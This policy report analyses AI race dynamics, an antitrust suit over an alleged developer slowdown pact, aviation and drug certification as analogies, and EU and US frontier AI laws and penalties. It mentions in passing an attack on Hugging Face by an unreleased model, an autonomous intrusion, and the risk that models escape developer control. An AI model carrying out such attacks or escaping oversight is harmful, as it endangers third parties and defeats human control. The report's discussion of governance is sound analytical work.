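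The plaintiffs accuse the companies of a single violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. In their complaint, they say the alleged agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, writes that the complaint has no internal documents or confidential witnesses behind it. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the approving replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. As confirmation, they cite a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that OpenAI had begun cooperating with Anthropic and Google DeepMind some weeks earlier.

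The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver shows the companies knew their plan was legally risky, and that OpenAI's decision to proceed without a waiver shows intent. If courts accepted this reasoning, companies would have a reason not to ask the government whether a safety agreement was lawful.

The alleged injury is also unusual, because customers in a price-fixing case normally complain that a price went up, and here it stayed the same. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for a stream of improvements and will receive fewer of them. They call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge" (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). If the slowdown reduced the value of a $20 monthly subscription from $20 to $18, each subscriber would lose $2 a month, or $6 once damages are tripled. For ten million subscribers, the tripled damages would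 be $720 million a year.

Such a figure would be very hard to prove, because someone would have to establish how good the models would have been without the agreement. The plaintiffs concede that no effect on products had yet appeared when they sued. They may also struggle to prove that there was an agreement. The four executives had endorsed a goal without settling any terms, and a court could treat their posts as opinions. The weeks of joint work are stronger evidence of coordination, but the companies may have been discussing safety tests rather than limits on progress.

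The plaintiffs want triple damages, a jury trial and an order to end the alleged agreement. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake or object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Companies are generally allowed to lobby the government together, even for laws that would reduce competition. This rule probably protects the July statement in which AI employees asked for government help with pacing.

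At the beginning of October, the companies had not answered the complaint, and the court had not certified a class. The companies' responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court scheduled the first case conference for December 23.

### The argument over an exemption

Amodei proposed that the government mediate talks between AI companies, or at least permit them by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Each position makes sense for a different part of Amodei's plan. OpenAI could start admitting embedded evaluators without a waiver, because this requires no agreement with competitors. But the companies would need legal protection for joint limits on progress, and a waiver that covered only conversations might not protect an agreement that came out of them.

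The companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration used that phrase because it suspects the companies want to protect themselves from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also questioned their sincerity because they were asking for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. But the two requests are consistent, since either a regulation or a lawful agreement could assure a careful company that its rivals would be careful too.

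Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. An exemption would be valuable even to a company that did not care about safety. Developers spend heavily to avoid falling behind each other, and if they could lawfully agree to release new models less often, they could cut that spending while charging the same for subscriptions. But a sincere company would want the exemption too, so the request is little evidence of motive. The terms a company would accept are better evidence, because one interested mainly in safety should be willing to accept a short time limit, government observers and a ban on discussing prices.

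In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the government. One warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought that *Professional Engineers* might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition at all, which would limit what guidance could achieve. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one panelist was willing to consider an exemption.

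### Ways to reduce the legal risk

The quickest remedy may be a business review letter. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it intends to sue or declines to say. In July 2020 the department cleared six drug companies to share information about manufacturing Covid-19 antibody treatments, as long as they did not exchange information about prices. AI companies could submit a plan for common tests in the same way.

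Such a letter states only the department's present intentions. It would not have prevented the Buist lawsuit, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even if the department has issued one. Felstead suggests that AI companies may have avoided asking for a letter because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before. Officials have at least shown some interest. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that one told a conference that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

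The government could also create a safe harbor, a category of cooperation that it promises not to challenge. The Justice Department and the FTC included one for joint research in guidelines they issued in 2000, on the condition that at least three other independent research efforts could compete with the joint project. A project between two of the five leading American developers might have qualified, but not a project among all five, and the safe harbor did not cover agreements that were illegal per se. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024.

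On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into new guidance. They extended the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21 (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026). Felstead reports that several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. The agencies were still revising the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and the Chamber's experts were still asking for the guidance in November.

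Congress could give stronger protection by writing a safe harbor into law. In 2015 it exempted companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for companies that exchange information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. The agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also supports a bill to protect joint work on AI security risks. The institute's draft would help companies warn each other about a dangerous model, but it does not clearly cover a promise to stop building one. Felstead proposes amending the research law to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers and are transparent, temporary and open to review.

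The Defense Production Act offers a possible route to a joint pause without a new law. Section 708 lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for the national defense. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less restrictive of competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust suits, including private ones. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It might be able to use the same power for AI systems that threaten critical infrastructure, but the administration, which called the companies' request moat-digging, would have to approve the agreement.

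These measures would protect companies to very different degrees:

| Remedy | Who has to act | Protection from private suits | Could it cover a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | None | Possibly, but only against the department |
| Safe harbor in guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | None | Possibly, but only against those agencies |
| Safe harbor in a statute | Congress | Yes | Only if the text includes pauses |
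| Defense Production Act agreement | President and attorney general | A defense in court | Yes, if it serves the national defense |
| Law requiring a pause | Congress | Yes, for what the law requires | Yes |

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal options leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. This is plausible for research and testing. For a pause, Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring it, but that such a law is unlikely in the near term. The law would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement, and the government could punish cheating without relying on a private contract.

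### European Union law

An American exemption would not protect companies from European law, which applies to agreements that restrict competition in the EU even if the companies are based elsewhere. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement.

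European law also allows an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement between washing machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. Buyers would save on electricity, and pollution would fall. AI companies could cite that decision to defend an agreement not to release models that fail a safety test. It would give less support to a general slowdown, because the washing machine makers remained free to develop better machines as fast as they liked.

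## Permission before sale and professional codes: aviation and medicine

Aircraft makers and drug companies do not need to agree with their rivals to hold back untested products, because the law forbids any of them to sell a product without a regulator's permission. A firm cannot get to market first by cutting its tests short if the regulator withholds permission until the tests are complete.

Selling without permission is also easy to detect, because a company cannot sell airliners in secret, although it may be able to hide a skipped test for years. A careless product can still pass the regulator's test. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone rusher earned 4 and would have earned 3 by being careful. If a product that fails earns nothing, the regulator needs to reject only slightly more than one in four careless products to make rushing the worse choice against a careful rival. Companies still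 compete to pass sooner, and one way to do that is to persuade the regulator to require less.

### How an aircraft gets permission to fly

Under aircraft safety standards, any catastrophic failure must have a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it, according to *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production*. At that rate, a fleet of 5,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would suffer a given catastrophic failure about once in 67 years. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts.

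The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases:

| Phase | What the manufacturer does | What the FAA does |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Presents the aircraft and applies for approval | Assigns a manager and begins to assess the risks |
| Choice of rules | Proposes how to handle novel features | Decides which rules apply and grants any exemptions |
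| Planning | Explains how it will show that it meets each rule | Judges whether the methods are sound |
| Building | Sets up its factory and quality checks | Audits the factory |
| Testing | Supplies safety assessments, runs tests and fixes faults | Inspects prototypes and oversees test flights |
| Design approval | Completes the documents, including the flight manual | Issues a type certificate |
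| Production approval | Shows that it can build the same aircraft repeatedly | Issues a production certificate |

*Airworthiness* explains that a type certificate approves a design but does not allow anyone to fly a particular aircraft. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate. A manufacturer with a production certificate can get an airworthiness certificate without proving the design again, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type.

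### Learning from accidents and near misses

Certification cannot catch every fault, so aviation also depends on what people learn after an aircraft enters service. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

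NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976 to spread aviation safety warnings. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, though this does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar system could give AI companies less reason to avoid looking for incidents.

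The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the FAA. It cannot make rules, so it has none to defend, and it often criticizes the FAA. After two battery fires on Boeing's new 787 in January 2013, it blamed both Boeing's safety assumptions and the FAA's oversight. The board can investigate an accident without the manufacturer's consent, but METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the Hugging Face attack from inside the company.

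Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA began working together more closely in 1997, after 13 major accidents had killed 841 people in 30 months. They formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and adopted a White House commission's goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, describes the team's method in AeroSafety World (2007).

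The team first studied crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. Analysts broke ten such accidents into sequences of events, identified what had gone wrong at each step and listed 106 possible remedies. A second group dropped those that would do little good or were impractical, and turned the rest into a few projects, each assigned to named organizations. Membership is voluntary, but organizations send senior officials who can commit them to act. Members can speak frankly because nobody may pass on their sensitive data without their consent.

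Matthews reports that the risk of fatal accidents had fallen 73% by 2007. This was the team's own estimate, based as much on judgement as on a count of crashes, because its analysts had judged how much each project would reduce the risk of repeating past accidents. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that the fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but credits the team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

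It is hard to separate these causes. In 2000, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which prevented the kind of crash the team had studied first. The team also began work after an unusually bad run of accidents, so the record would probably have improved somewhat anyway. The team probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, but nobody can say how much.

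A smaller success is easier to trace to shared data. Reports from several airlines showed that the ground-warning equipment sometimes gave false alarms and that pilots were learning to ignore it. The team developed two remedies, and reports of false alarms fell. Airlines could share this information without helping competitors much, which is harder for AI developers to do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

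Boeing needed permission before it could sell an airliner, but competition still damaged safety there. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that burned up to 15% less fuel. Boeing had been planning a completely new aircraft. It dropped that plan in 2011 when American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for over a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Putting new engines on the old 737 would take less time than designing a new aircraft, and would cost about $3 billion instead of $10 billion.

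The bigger engines had to sit higher and further forward, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. But MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety. If it had, the FAA would have examined the software more closely.

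Boeing had to get certification, so it tried to limit the tests and pilot training that regulators would require. In 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because regulators might demand more of both if they thought it was new. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS went wrong in a simulator, and had considered the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance is based on pilots responding within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had told the agency about this test.

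In March 2016, Boeing managers gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours, the company got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been given more power.

Boeing's employees could represent the FAA because the law lets the agency delegate certification work to a manufacturer's staff. The FAA says this gives it access to more experts and that it has never let companies certify themselves. But the manufacturer pays these representatives. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's representatives, 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure". The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had only 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

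The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157, bringing the total to 346. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

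Democratic staff wrote the House report, but other official investigations reached similar conclusions about the certification failures. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An international panel found that the process was good at checking individual changes to an old design but poor at checking their combined effect. In late 2019 an FAA web page still described the changes from the previous 737 as minor, though the agency now calls them major.

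Boeing was behind and cut corners to catch up, but none of these findings suggests that Airbus reduced its own precautions in response, so this was not a full race to the bottom. By early 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, far more than the $7 billion it had expected to save by not designing a new aircraft. The prospect of such a loss had not made the company careful enough, perhaps because its managers did not believe the aircraft was dangerous.

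### What changed after the crashes

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly. It also dropped its opposition to simulator training. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. Even then, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted when MCAS failed.

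Congress passed a law in December 2020 that required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over their representatives. Since 2022, manufacturers have had to investigate any interference with those representatives and report the results to the FAA. The agency had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019. It later let the company issue them on alternating weeks, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*, and has since allowed Boeing to resume this work.

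These reforms have not solved every problem. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the following month a group of experts made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA. The inspector general's recommendation to update the rule for changed designs is still listed as unfinished. But the FAA seems more willing to make Boeing wait. The smallest MAX, the 737-7, was still awaiting approval in July 2026 after 441 test flights, partly because Boeing had to finish certifying a fix for its engine anti-ice system, according to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026).

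### Drug approval

American companies have needed permission to sell new drugs since 1938. The year before, a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid had killed more than 100 people. Its manufacturer had not tested whether it was toxic before selling it. Since 1962, companies have also had to show that a drug works.

A company developing a drug starts with laboratory and animal tests. Before testing the drug on people, it must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can stop the trial, and get an ethics board to approve them. The first trial usually involves 20 to 100 people and is mainly meant to test safety and doses. The next may involve several hundred patients, and the last stage up to about 3,000. The FDA then reviews the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug.

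These trials can miss rare or delayed harm. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and about 20 million Americans had taken it by 2004. Its maker withdrew it that year because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA can therefore require further studies after approval, add warnings or withdraw a drug.

Requiring permission before sale can also shift pressure to hurry from the company to the regulator. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund FDA reviews, and in return the FDA has worked to deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed some of their data. Slow reviews can also harm patients who are waiting for a drug that works.

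### Could AI developers refuse unsafe work?

Medicine also regulates individuals. Doctors need a license to practice and can lose it for serious misconduct, even if an employer ordered the misconduct. Hospitals have ethics committees, and research review boards can block a study.

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) argue in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* that AI development should become a similar profession. They describe developers who discover that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing the discrimination may make the tool perform worse, and managers may ignore or replace developers who complain. The developers would like AI to be ethical, but they also need their jobs.

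Strümke and colleagues see this as the source of the dilemma between companies. If no company could find people willing to do unethical work, none could use it to get ahead of its rivals. The researchers would require a license for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. National professional bodies would keep registers and write the codes, and a developer who broke the code could lose the license. The researchers still want laws to regulate companies, but argue that laws change too slowly and that companies find loopholes.

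A license would change what an engineer risks by following an order. Suppose an engineer would lose $500,000 in pay and shares by refusing to help with an unsafe release. Helping might cost an unlicensed engineer nothing, but a licensed one might face a 10% chance of losing a career worth $10 million. That is an expected loss of $1 million, so refusing would be cheaper. A replacement would face the same risk, so the company would find it harder to hire one.

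The code would have to be specific for this to work. It is unclear, for instance, whether an engineer should lose a license for releasing a model after one week of automated tests. Strümke and colleagues admit that it is difficult even to define an AI developer, since many already belong to other professions, and that large companies might take over the bodies that write the codes. The executives who choose a release date might not need a license.

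Boeing's experience suggests that a professional duty may not be enough. Its representatives had a formal duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid them, and some failed to pass on important information. Medical licenses also did not prevent the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The study ended in 1972 after a newspaper exposed it, and Congress then required ethics boards to review research on people.

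AI engineers can sometimes refuse work without a license to protect, if enough of them act together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google chose not to renew it. But other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, and it did so within days. Staff have this power because skilled researchers are scarce. One engineer acting alone has much less power, and companies will depend less on researchers as they automate their research.

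In Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), the political philosopher Rob Reich argues that the AI field needs shared norms, backed by outside audits. He says companies' own codes achieve little if bad practices continue elsewhere. His example is gene editing, where biologists agreed on a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a researcher in China edited embryos anyway, journals and conferences shunned him and the Chinese government imprisoned him. Reich knew of almost no AI researcher who had lost their standing over a model.

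But the moratorium did not prevent the experiment, and embryo editing had no market comparable to AI's. An AI researcher whose peers disapproved could still find a company willing to pay a very high salary. Norms might work better against conduct that nearly everyone in the field condemns, such as hiding a dangerous test result, than in disputes about how quickly to release a model.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

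Some proposals would test AI the way the FAA tests aircraft, but nobody has agreed on the tests. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail, but they have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a model will escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon.

AI models have far more uses than an aircraft or a drug. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, though doctors may prescribe it for others. A regulator could similarly approve an AI model for reading X-rays, but could not test a general-purpose model for everything customers might do with it. It could instead check for a list of known dangers, but would miss any others.

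Permission before sale would also come too late to prevent harm from unreleased models, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that was denied permission to sell a model could still use it to build the next one, so the race would continue inside the company. Aviation and medical regulators address this problem by controlling tests as well as sales. A manufacturer needs an experimental certificate to fly a prototype, and Reich points out that people who invent a drug in a garage can't just try it on their neighbors. An AI regulator would similarly need control over dangerous tests and internal use.

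The speed of AI development makes long reviews impractical. The FAA usually takes three to five years to certify a changed aircraft and five to nine for a new one, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and had GPT-6.1 Astra nearly ready nine months later. A review of AI models could be much shorter and still discourage racing, as long as every developer had to wait for it. But developers would have a reason to present each model as a minor update, much as Boeing did with MCAS. Ten small updates could add up to a very different model, so the regulator would need to compare each version with the last one it had fully tested.

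## Laws that bind AI developers

European Union and American state laws mainly require developers of frontier models to explain how they handle serious risks and to report accidents. None of them requires companies to get permission before releasing a model, as the FAA does for aircraft and the FDA does for drugs. The US federal government came closest to requiring a permit in June 2026, when it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

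| Regime | Who must comply | Main duties | How officials learn of a breach | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Company documents, incident reports, complaints, official tests | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
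| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents | Incident reports, whistleblowers, outside critics | Only what the company's own framework requires |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers earning over $500 million a year | Much the same as California's, with faster incident reports | Filings with a new state office | Much the same as California's |
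| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar, plus independent audits from 2028 | Annual audits | No direct limit |
| US federal measures of 2026 | Unpublished | Give officials early access and delay a release if asked | Officials examine models before release | Has delayed two companies' models |

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and covers foreign companies that offer them in Europe. Every provider must have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give other businesses the information they need to build on the model, though the Act exempts many open-weight models from these two duties.

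The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has it. A cluster of 100,000 modern chips can perform that many operations in about three days. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Open-weight models at this level get no exemption.

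The Act does not specify how to assess a systemic risk or how much testing is enough. Independent experts consulted companies, academics and campaigners, then set out much of this detail in a Code of Practice published in July 2025. A company can sign the Code and use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission can also count signing in a company's favor when setting a fine.

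The Code's safety and security chapter covers four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A signatory must decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, and must not continue developing, selling or using a model that exceeds that level. It must also send the Commission a report on each new model, and it usually has to bring in outside evaluators. If a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, the company must send a first report within two days.

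The duty to stop is the requirement most likely to slow a developer down. Each company still sets its own limits, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but the Commission can now read the company's reasoning and challenge a limit that seems too lenient.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Microsoft also signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still requires Meta to manage the same risks as the signatories, and its rivals know this. If the Code had been purely voluntary, Meta would have had no such duty, and its rivals would have had reason to worry.

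### European enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office could only engage companies informally until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, require companies to reduce risks and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model.

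The office has chosen to start gently, with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. The Commission describes these as its "first tool of choice" and says that in one important way nothing changed in August, because it had already been holding them for a year. A trade group for small technology firms complained that the first autonomous intrusion on record had come days before the power to fine took effect, and that Europe had responded with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

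Private talks are a sensible way for a new regulator to learn, and companies may be more candid in them. But a developer cannot see what the office has told its competitors to fix, so the talks do little to show it whether they are being careful. The office could help by publishing the number and kind of problems it finds, even without naming companies.

The Act may also fail to cover models that a developer uses only internally, like those behind the attack on Hugging Face, because most of its duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market.

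### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, so the law covers at least some of what happens before release. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

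This law makes it illegal for a company to break its own published framework, which is why the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the wording of OpenAI's rules. The drawback is that each extra promise gives a company something else it can be sued over, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise less. A framework that says "we will test for dangerous abilities" is much harder to violate than one that says "we will test for eight weeks".

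The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than California's law. It would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, removing the prohibition and cutting the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

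Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors can see private evidence that isn't available to officials reading a published framework. How much the audits add will depend on whether auditors can criticize a weak framework or only confirm that the company follows it, as with the chemical industry's certificates.

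None of the three laws limits how fast a company may train or release models. Anthropic supported all three. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company began with disclosure because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers, while disclosure would produce the evidence for better-targeted laws. He argues that this evidence is now available and that disclosure is no longer enough.

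### Licensing without a licensing law

Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking led President Trump to sign an executive order on June 2. The order set up a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities and a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. By its terms, it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

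Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the public version of the model. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the result a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable. A company that cannot check every user's nationality can hardly obey such a ban without withdrawing the model from everyone. Anthropic withdrew both models, which returned on July 1.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman announced the change as "bad news". The administration cleared a wider release on July 8. OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

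Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. OpenAI had good reason to agree because it could see what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The administration finished its framework in August but kept it secret. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published by Lawfare in October, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

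Some critics of the government's methods do not object to it having power over releases. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports letting officials block unsafe models, but calls this version "arbitrary" and suggests that the administration may have been punishing Anthropic for a dispute over military uses of Claude. The Center for American Progress also worries about favoritism, but accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. Export controls are an example of "regulatory debt", which *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes as building up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to set up a new expert agency.

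These interventions delayed releases more than any of the state laws did, but they probably did little to discourage racing. Suppose that each firm in the assurance problem expects to lose 1 from an arbitrary government block, however careful it is. If its rival is careful, a firm then earns 2 by being careful and 1.5 by rushing, instead of 3 and 2.5. If its rival rushes, it earns 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing, instead of 1 and 2. Each firm still has to be two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful before being careful is the better choice. The threat of a block makes care more attractive only if careless firms are more likely to be blocked, and firms cannot know whether they are while the criteria are secret.

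### How large the penalties are

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. This makes it possible to compare the maximum fines:

| Penalty | Maximum | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, each violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | 23 minutes |
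| EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days |

If Anthropic earned at this rate for a full year, the largest fine the EU could impose on it would be about $2 billion. California would have to prove about 2,000 separate violations to reach the same amount, although it can also sue under other laws, as it did over the attack on Hugging Face. The EU's €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

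How well these fines deter a company depends on what it gains by cutting corners. Suppose Anthropic skips a month of tests to release a model 30 days early, and the model adds 10% to its revenue. The early release is worth three days' revenue, or about $550 million. A $1 million fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to get caught. The largest EU fine would do so only if the chance of paying it were above 27%, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

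An order that blocks the model for 30 days, on the other hand, takes back the whole month the company gained. Officials do not have to estimate what the month was worth, and the penalty grows with the value of the model. In the races Han and colleagues simulated, confiscating a careless firm's current income had little effect because the firm kept its lead. A block can remove the lead, as long as the company cannot use the model internally in the meantime.

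Even a short block is expensive. Mythos and Fable were unavailable for 19 days. A company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would lose about $700 million if its revenue fell by a fifth for that long.

### What Anthropic proposed in June

On June 10, two days before the Commerce Department acted, Amodei called for Congress to regulate frontier AI somewhat as the FAA regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model or reverse its release. Amodei also wanted protections against political favoritism, which were not in place when Anthropic soon had reason to want them.

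Anthropic's detailed plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, which would avoid penalties that a company can earn back in eight minutes.

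Companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This system would be stricter than the White House Accord, under which each company picks its own auditor.

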